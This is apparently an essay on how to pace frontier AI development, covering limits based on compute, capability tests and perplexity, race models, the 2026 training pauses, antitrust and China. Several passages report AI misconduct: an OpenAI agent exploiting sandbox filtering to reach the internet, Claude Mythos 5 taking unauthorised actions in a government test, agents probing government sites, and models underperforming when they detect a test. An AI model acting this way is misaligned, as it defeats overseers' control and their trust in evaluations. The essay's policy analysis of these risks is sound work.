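Anyone who sets a limit also has to judge what the next model will be able to do. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely an AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

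Company leaders, by contrast, have tended to predict progress too early. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but that did not happen across the software industry as a whole in that time.

This supports the insiders' case. A regulator who relied on the superforecasters would have set limits too late, while one who relied on Amodei would have set them too early, which is usually the safer mistake.

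A couple of accurate forecasts by company leaders are only limited evidence that they can predict AI progress. Leaders have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, and anyone who always predicts it will look right during a boom. They also partly control what they are forecasting, since they decide how much to spend and when to release a model.

More importantly, these were forecasts of what AI would be able to do, so they provide little evidence about who best predicts harm. A chief executive may foresee that agents will soon be excellent hackers but not that the company's own agents will hack a government website during testing. A forecasting record useful for setting the pace of AI development would include forecasts of incidents and of whether safeguards would hold.

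### How much risk to accept

Even if everyone agreed that training a certain model carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, two equally skilled engineers could disagree about whether to train it. One might care more about curing diseases sooner, and the other about the people who might die if it went wrong. Learning more about the model would not settle their disagreement.

Companies currently make this decision. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without enough safeguards. Whether novices can make a weapon with a model's help is a technical question, but how much risk is intolerable is a political one. When one technical document covers both, readers can easily miss that a private company has answered the political question.

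Voters and legislators can't weigh a risk they don't understand, as an insider could point out. That is a good reason for companies to explain the risk and for governments to employ people who can check the explanation, but not for companies to set the limit themselves.

### Limits on computing power

Whoever sets the limit will need to define it by something measurable. Computing power is the most familiar choice. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. *National Governance* puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, which is sensible because the relationship between computing power and ability changes quickly.

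Anthropic's Sam McCandlish recently gave an example of that change. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If McCandlish counted the same kinds of training as the law does, most of this year's Claude models fall outside that definition, even though they are among the most capable in the world.

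In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) saw part of this problem early, pointing out that laws on frontier AI mostly assumed that capability came from larger pretraining runs, while companies were starting to get more out of models by letting them reason for longer when answering. Caputo also cited evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", which has held up less well, since the newest models' pretraining results are much better than those of two years ago.

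A company trying to get around a limit on training could train a smaller model and use more computing power each time the model runs. It could also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or split one training run into several that each stay under the limit. Some of these are normal ways to save money, so a regulator would struggle to tell evasion from good engineering.

A limit on all the computing power that a company uses to improve its models would be harder to avoid. But companies could still relabel capabilities work as something else, which the AI Futures Project also worried about. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) looks for a definition that would hold up against this. The simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer to leave out some safety research and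 product work, so that companies can use their remaining computing power for safety and the public still gets access to models. In doubtful cases, they would count the work as capabilities research.

That is the right side to err on if the aim is to slow progress, but the rule would give companies less reason to do valuable safety research that also improves models.

### Limits on tested abilities

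A capability test comes closer to measuring what people fear. For example, a rule might bar companies from internally using a model that can take over a well-defended network, unless the company has shown that it can contain the model.

Companies already use tests in roughly this way. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that they justify releasing a model partly by citing an upper bound on its risk. A model that fails a test much easier than a real attack probably can't carry out the attack. Once a model passes, the test no longer provides that reassurance, and someone has to build a harder one. Zero Energy was the British institute's hardest network, and two models now beat it every time, so it can't show how much better the next model is.

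Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the same problem at METR. The abilities that matter for speeding up AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure, and a limit on recursive self-improvement would need to track them.

Tests are also easy to game. A company that wants to stay under a limit has a reason to seek a low score, and it could give the model poor tools during the test or train it to do badly on similar tasks. A model might also perform below its ability, without being told to, when it detects signs of a test. Examiners can make gaming harder by keeping their tests secret and by training a copy of the model themselves to bring out its full ability. Both require a lot of access, and the second also requires the skill and computing power to train a frontier model.

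### Limits on time

Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait avoids most of these measurement problems, because anyone can count days.

But someone has to decide when the waiting period starts. Companies save copies of a model throughout training, and a late copy may be almost as capable as the finished model. If the wait begins when training ends, a company could keep the model officially unfinished for months and use the saved copies for research. The law would have to cover those copies too.

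A waiting period also delays harmless models for as long as dangerous ones, and a dangerous model doesn't become safe just because the period has ended.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plan. Companies would promise to stay within common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims.

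Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, with lower scores being better. Suppose that at four points in a sentence, a model gives the actual next word probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, the model's typical probability for the right word. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely words. A better model might assign 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/64 and give a perplexity of about 2.8.

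Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model. If these are natural logarithms for each token (a word or piece of a word), the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the recent model assigns about ten times as much probability as GPT-3.5 to a typical run of ten tokens.

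Pachocki argues that perplexity has remained a reliable guide to raw ability while other benchmarks went out of date within months. Models also won't soon run out of room to improve on it. Both are advantages over capability tests.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" and welcomes OpenAI's openness, but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. The most important is that loss measures only pretraining. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewarded for good results. Kaplan illustrates this with OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

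| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also reports Kaplan's view that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. For instance, it could spread the model's probabilities more evenly before an inspector measured them, which would raise the model's perplexity without changing which words it ranked first. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or practice settings, and has evidence that flaws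 in some of them contributed to recent incidents.

These objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measurements could work alongside Amodei's waiting period. So the two companies' scientists seem closer to agreement than their exchange might suggest.

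Using several measures makes gaming harder, because a trick that defeats one often fails against another. Spreading out a model's probabilities raises its perplexity but doesn't change its score on a coding test. Training a smaller model for longer with reinforcement learning keeps the loss high but shows up in the capability score and in the company's total computing use. A company could still try to cheat on every measure at once, but it would need many employees to help, and one of them might reveal it.

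### A test of insiders' judgment

Governments could test the claim that only insiders understand the technology well enough to set its pace. Before a company starts using a new model internally, its own staff and a public institute with the same access could each predict which tests the model will pass, what kinds of misbehaviour will turn up in the first three months, and how much the model will speed up research. They would seal their predictions and later compare them with what happened.

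If the institute did about as well as the company over several models, insiders would lose their best argument for deciding alone. If the company did much better, there would be a good case for letting its staff design the tests and propose the technical thresholds, with the institute checking their work. If both did badly, the case for crude limits on time or computing power would be stronger, because nobody could be trusted to say when a model was safe enough for an exception.

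The institute would need access to unreleased models for this, and the company would have to report incidents to it within days. Even then, the results could not settle what chance of disaster a government should accept. Under the AI Futures Project's risk cap, legislators would at least have to state that chance as a number.

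## Can a company slow down while its rivals do not?

A company may know where it ought to stop and still carry on because it fears that a competitor won't stop. Pacing the Frontier, the open letter that AI company employees signed in July, says that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do. If the comparison is right, self-restraint will fail however sincere the companies are. The best-known mathematical model of an AI race gives slightly more reason for hope, at least for a company with a large lead.

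### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability, then chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to make its AI certainly safe). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

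A team gets 1 for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes precautions of 0.5, the rival can win by cutting its own to just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth about 0.3 to the rival, while losing is worth 0.25 (a 50% chance of getting 0.5). So the rival cuts, and the leader has to cut too. They stop when the leader is at 0.4 and the rival is at 0.2, because the rival could then win only by going below 0.2, which would be worth less than the 0.2 it already expects from losing. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

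Both companies would prefer a binding deal under which the leader took full precautions. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.5. Without the deal, a leader that took full precautions would lose to a rival that set its precautions just below 0.8.

When capabilities are public, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.5 would have let this leader take full precautions. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a company far enough ahead can slow down alone without losing out, and it can slow down more if the companies dislike each other less.

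The table applies the model to companies whose capabilities chance spreads evenly between 0 and 1, again with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each company knows | Chance of disaster with two companies | Chance of disaster with five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra competitors generally make disaster more likely in all three cases. But if each company knows only its own capability and barely minds losing (enmity below about 0.14), a third company slightly reduces the danger, because the best of three companies is usually more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions.

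A more surprising result is that companies in the model are safest when they know nothing about who is ahead, because a small cut in precautions is then unlikely to change who wins. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions. This counts a little against publishing detailed measurements of unreleased AI systems, as Anthropic did on 4 December, since competitors can use them to judge how far ahead it is. But companies also need information to check that others are keeping a deal, and the paper's model doesn't include deals. An examiner who saw every company's results and told the others only whether each was complying would let them check this without revealing the size of the lead.

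### Where the model departs from reality

The model assumes a single race with one winner. Real companies finish a new AI model every few months, and a company that loses six weeks may make them up later. Precautions also don't always slow a company down. The Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to stop some training for two weeks, so better isolation beforehand might have saved time. These differences make restraint easier than the model implies. Customers who want reliable products, staff who threaten to leave and courts that award damages also make it easier.

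Other differences between the model and reality make slowing down harder. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a company in third place can also lose control of an AI. The teams in the model also agree on how much risk remains at a given level of precautions, while real executives disagree and tend to trust themselves more than their rivals.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shows how a company's trust in itself can keep a race going. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they build it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, so even leaders appalled by a 20% chance of disaster would have reason to continue. Many people at Anthropic probably reason roughly this way. But OpenAI's leaders can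 reason the same way about their own company, and then neither company stops.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed training at least four times in the second half of 2026.

| Pause | What stopped | How long it lasted | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold on 18 August | Anthropic also paused some training, after incidents of its own |
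| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | OpenAI was pausing or slowing in the same period |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and internal tool use of its most capable models | From about 25 September to 1 October | No rival is known to have followed |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | OpenAI proposed shared limits but no delay of its own |

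OpenAI and Anthropic did not coordinate their summer pauses. In mid-August Anthropic was still saying that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had stopped some training after two incidents, which included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the two companies as competing to look more attuned to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. Each was reacting to its own failures, but because they paused at around the same time, neither can have lost much ground to the other.

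OpenAI has not said how much its summer pause cost. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" and reports that the company's new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. That overhead continues after a pause ends. Altman accepts it, and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

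The September halt is a clearer case of a company stopping alone. An OpenAI agent had exploited weak filtering in its sandbox to reach a public chatbot on the internet. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that OpenAI decided to abandon the training run involved. The company lost that run and about six days, but it kept its revenue because ChatGPT stayed in service. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems three weeks after training resumed, so OpenAI may have restarted before it had found them all.

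Anthropic's delay to pretraining is longer, and no incident forced it. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) points out that the delay came less than two weeks after the company's record share sale. New shareholders had just paid for fast growth. Anthropic is moving staff to safety work from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, which Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) describes as the teams that push the frontier. If Anthropic leads its American rivals by three months, the six-week delay equals half that lead.

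The delay could set Anthropic back less than it seems. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and was moving on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. That is possible, since Anthropic had an unreleased model from November that was well ahead of anything it sold, which left plenty of work for its researchers and chips. A third commenter replies that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably expose it.

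Pauses of a week or a month evidently don't ruin a company. By December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was beating the hardest network British government testers had built. But none of these pauses is known to have used up a company's whole lead, which is when the race model predicts that restraint will break down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions to slow down.

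### What the safety frameworks promise

AI companies wrote safety frameworks to make decisions about slowing down less ad hoc. Anthropic's first one, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced the required safeguards. It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. OpenAI's first framework followed three months later and barred further development of any model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards.

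The companies then made these promises conditional on their rivals' behavior. A later version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, but the framework still required safeguards during development for any model that reached the critical level. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on what others did.

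In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new version's reasoning that if one developer paused while others moved forward without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This follows from the race model if the company that pauses is the most careful one, but every company can make that argument about itself. The change removed the industry's clearest promise of unilateral restraint, though Anthropic did pause six months later.

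On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, and it slowed Astra's development, as its framework required. Axios suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks. A written rule seems to have helped, since executives had to apply a decision they had already made in public. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework within two weeks.

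Anthropic's revised policy faced a major test on 10 November, when the company said it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. No automatic halt followed, and the share sale went ahead nine days later. By the end of the month Anthropic had announced the pretraining delay, the 14-day wait before using new models for research and the transfer of staff, which Amodei presented as voluntary first steps towards the law he wants. Anthropic did slow down after passing its threshold, but nobody outside the company could have predicted the size of the slowdown from the policy, or insisted on it.

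### Scores for voluntary commitments

Most systematic studies of whether AI companies keep their promises are from 2025, which makes them old for this field. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies that year on eight promises they had made to the White House, most of them in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17% on that promise, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

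The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights without saying so would also have scored zero. But more than three years after the first of those promises, Amodei gave the security of Anthropic's weights as a main reason for delaying pretraining, which suggests that undisclosed protections don't fully explain the low scores.

Companies have also kept promises about safety documents late or incompletely. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Others joined later, but METR counted only 12 companies with such policies in 2025. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published the safety documentation weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians protested the delay.

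None of the eight White House promises required a company to slow down. If companies keep about half of their less demanding promises, they probably won't do better with one that could make them lose their lead.

### Coordinated pausing

A company might keep a promise to pause more readily if its rivals had to pause too. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for this with five steps:

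1. Developers or outside examiners test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, stops releasing them, restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
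5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

This pause would start when a model fails a test and end when developers meet the safety thresholds, unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023. The scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement with one another. They could each give the same auditor the right to warn the others. Or a government could require the whole procedure.

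In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Under the scheme, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop work on comparable models while OpenAI investigated. Instead, only OpenAI slowed down, and a week later Anthropic explained why it did not need to.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme leaves open what counts as failing a test and which models are "similar", and companies would argue about both. A developer has a reason not to test hard if a bad result would halt its best model, so outsiders would have to do the testing. A company a few months behind might have nothing similar to pause, and could catch up while the leaders waited. That would be tolerable if the laggard had to stop when it reached the same capability, but the leaders would have to trust it to do so.

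### Antitrust law

In September Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing, as Nolan reports. It may not be easy to make one lawful.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those that fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their benefits. A promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to train models beyond a certain level resembles a limit on output. The companies could reply that it is a safety standard, and courts generally judge standards more leniently, by weighing their effect on competition.

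But a 1978 Supreme Court decision weakens the most natural defence of an agreement to slow AI. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court ruled that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that agreed to slow AI because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

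A company may legally delay on its own, and competitors may jointly lobby for a law that slows them all, but they risk violating antitrust law if they agree privately to hold back. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and anyone who suffers a loss can sue for three times the amount. State attorneys general and private customers could sue over a safety agreement even if Sacks is right that the current Justice Department would not object to it.

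Congress could pass the antitrust exemption for safety talks that Amodei wants, but smaller steps are possible under existing law. The companies could describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the agreement. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used that power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

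A reasonable exemption would cover only tests, capability thresholds and the timing of training runs, and would exclude prices, customers and pay. It would require an official to be present at discussions and would expire after a few years. Alaga and Schuett think that a shared auditor could avoid some of the antitrust problem because the companies would not deal with one another directly. This arrangement may help companies exchange test results, but it is less likely to protect an agreement to stop, since courts have long held that competitors can conspire through a go-between.

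Even with an exemption, no company would have to agree to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, ABC News reports, and if Meta stayed out, the race model would apply again because the others would face a competitor free to undercut them. Only a law could force Meta to take part, and American law does not cover DeepSeek or Moonshot.

### China

Competition with China is the most serious objection to slowing down, and Amodei accepts much of it. In a September passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian states. If the companies slow down by more than that lead, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

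In its strongest form, the objection is that American inspectors cannot enter a Chinese laboratory, so a Chinese company that promised to slow down could secretly carry on. If the United States gives up its lead, China will build the most powerful AI anyway, under a government that censors its critics and without the independent examiners Amodei wants. Americans would then face the risk of domination by a rival power as well as the risk of a disaster. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, so dangerous abilities could spread to anyone with enough chips while American companies were being careful. Berkowitz observes that nobody in China seems to be having the same kind of second thoughts.

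Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. His proposal could use up that lead quickly. In the earlier example, a 75-day wait delayed each generation of models by 38 to 75 days. At that rate, a six-month lead would last between two and five generations if Chinese developers kept up their present pace.

Rivals might slow down too, however. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, which train their models on the answers of stronger American models (distillation) and may steal algorithms or weights. If Chinese companies were delayed by half as much as American ones, the same American lead would last twice as long.

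Better security would weaken this reply, because if China could no longer copy American work, it would not slow down when America did. But China would then have to do more of the research itself, which should give America a longer lead to begin with. Either way, the United States gains some room to slow down, unless Chinese companies can already advance quickly on their own. Controls on chip exports also lengthen the lead, but not permanently, because smugglers evade them and China is building its own chips.

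The controls may also make a deal with China harder. Amodei wants Washington to keep them while it negotiates on safety. A joint slowdown on those terms would preserve an American lead that the controls are partly meant to create, so Chinese leaders would need a strong reason to accept it, such as fear of losing control of AI.

The talks this autumn have not gone that far. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Their governments are also setting up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said others wanted to stop American progress because "we're leading China by a lot", and that he intended to keep the lead.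 In the race model, though, a large lead allows the leader to slow down safely.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account emphasised keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Nothing announced so far limits training in either country or lets one check on the other. A hotline could still lead a government to slow its own companies if it heard how close a rival had come to disaster.

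### What would settle the point

Anthropic's delay is the closest thing to a test of whether one company can slow down alone. METR's team inside the company could publish the date pretraining starts and how much computing power went to other kinds of training before then. The claim that no lab can slow down alone will look exaggerated if Anthropic waits beyond January because its security is still not good enough and is still near the front of the field next summer. The claim will look right if Anthropic starts on time without meeting its own standard because a rival has released something better.

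The legal question would be easier to answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could draft a specific agreement to pause and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. If the department refused, they would know they need Congress to permit the agreement. If it approved and the companies still did not sign, something other than antitrust law had probably been stopping them.

Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models after American companies slow down would show how much Chinese progress depends on copying. If the American companies lose three months and the best Chinese models come about three months closer, Chinese progress does not depend much on copying, and the lead limits how long American companies can slow down as strictly as Amodei fears. If the gap barely changes, they can slow down for longer than he thinks. One such episode would not be conclusive, because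 estimates of the gap vary by months depending on the benchmark, but two or three with similar results would be strong evidence if embedded evaluators recorded the American dates.

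## Regulatory capture and the misuse of government power

If companies need a law or a legal exemption to slow down together, officials will have to write rules for some of the world's richest firms, and those firms will try to shape the rules. David Sacks expects the rules to serve the largest AI companies. Other critics worry more about the government, which wants AI for its military and intelligence agencies and, if given the power to block models, could use it against companies it dislikes. Events in 2026 gave some support to both worries.

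### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit, contrary to the idea that governments regulate only to correct market failures. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous.

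In Stigler's account, companies can capture a regulator without bribery because a small group of producers organises more easily than a large group of consumers, an idea he took from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). Suppose a rule moves $500 million a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each customer loses $5, which is too little to justify reading the bill. Each company gains $100 million, so it can afford to hire lobbyists, fund campaigns and offer officials jobs when they leave office. Politicians therefore hear from the five companies and almost nobody else.

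Some of Stigler's evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, and where railway journeys were so long that trucks hardly competed with the railways. Safety and road conditions explained only part of the pattern.

Stigler's famous line overclaims, as another essay in ProMarket argues. Governments sometimes pass laws that the regulated industry fights to the end. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture more carefully, as industry influence that produces a policy harmful to the public interest. Under this definition, Anthropic could lobby hard for a good law without capturing anyone. Companies that persuaded legislators to pass a uselessly weak law would have captured them, even if the law didn't keep out competitors.

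AI seems prone to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make capture more likely, and frontier AI meets all of them: fast innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

### How AI companies influence policy

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table lists the channels of influence that came up most often.

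| Channel | Interviews | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies promote their own safety policies as the model for regulation, or warn that rules would lose the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and provide the computing power that university researchers lack |
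| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and publicise flattering examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and want to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets |

Agenda-setting is particularly relevant to the pace of AI development. Several interviewees worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's first safety framework would become the starting point for legislation. California's SB 53 did start from them the following year. That may have been sensible, since the companies had already done the work.

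A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have all the statistics. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about whether a strategy will work. The debate between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity is somewhat similar. Somebody has to choose a measure, but while the experts argue about it, hardly anyone else can help decide how much risk to accept.

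Staff moves between government and industry are harder to judge. Interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who later lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have helped the French AI company Mistral. One interviewee expected more such moves once AI rules existed, because companies would compete to hire the people who had written them. But regulators also need people who have worked on frontier AI. A policy brief by von Knebel for the Canadian research institute Mila describes the same trade-off in secondments, which teach officials how the technology works but also give them friends and possible employers in the industry.

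Most interviewees thought capture would produce weak rules or none at all, a fear nearly opposite to Sacks's. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said legal barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees also thought industry had not yet captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any American frontier laws existed.

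Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They sorted capture tactics into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common argument for leaving companies alone was that regulation stifles innovation. Their definition is broad enough to include companies that simply break or reinterpret existing laws, and a count of news reports is better evidence of what journalists cover than of how often the tactics work. But they also point out that governments often cooperate, by dropping investigations or weakening rules to attract investment, which both Stigler's critics and his followers can use in their arguments.

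### Lobbying and election money

AI companies have spent money both for and against regulation, but considerably more against strict rules. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from about $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively in 2024. Meta spent about $26 million, though that covered every issue it lobbies on. These totals don't show which policies a company wanted. Anthropic, for example, lobbied for transparency laws and tighter chip controls.

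In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend without limit if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It favours light national rules over state laws, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta had committed about $65 million to its own political committees by February 2026, according to The New York Times.

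On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two opposing sums total more than nine times as much, although Public First Action has other donors. Anthropic also has a stake in the outcome, since its gift may help elect people who will vote on bills the company helped write.

Despite the larger sums spent, voters in November elected Democratic majorities whose House leader had promised to regulate AI. But a super PAC can be effective without winning a national election, because a state legislator who watched what happened to Bores might reasonably decide not to sponsor an AI bill.

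### The fixed-cost objection

Sacks's charge against Amodei's plan is a version of the older theory that big firms welcome rules small firms can't afford. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and don't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. The worry has good precedent. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even useful safety rules can reduce competition. Established drug companies can pay for the trials that regulators require far more easily than small ones can.

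Suppose that assessments, audits and space for embedded evaluators cost every company $10 million a year, and that waiting to use new models for research costs each company 2% of its revenue.

| | Company with revenue of $50 billion | Company with revenue of $1 billion | Company with revenue of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of compliance | $10 million (0.02% of revenue) | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (20%) |
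| Cost of waiting | $1 billion (2%) | $20 million (2%) | $1 million (2%) |
| Total | 2.02% | 3% | 22% |

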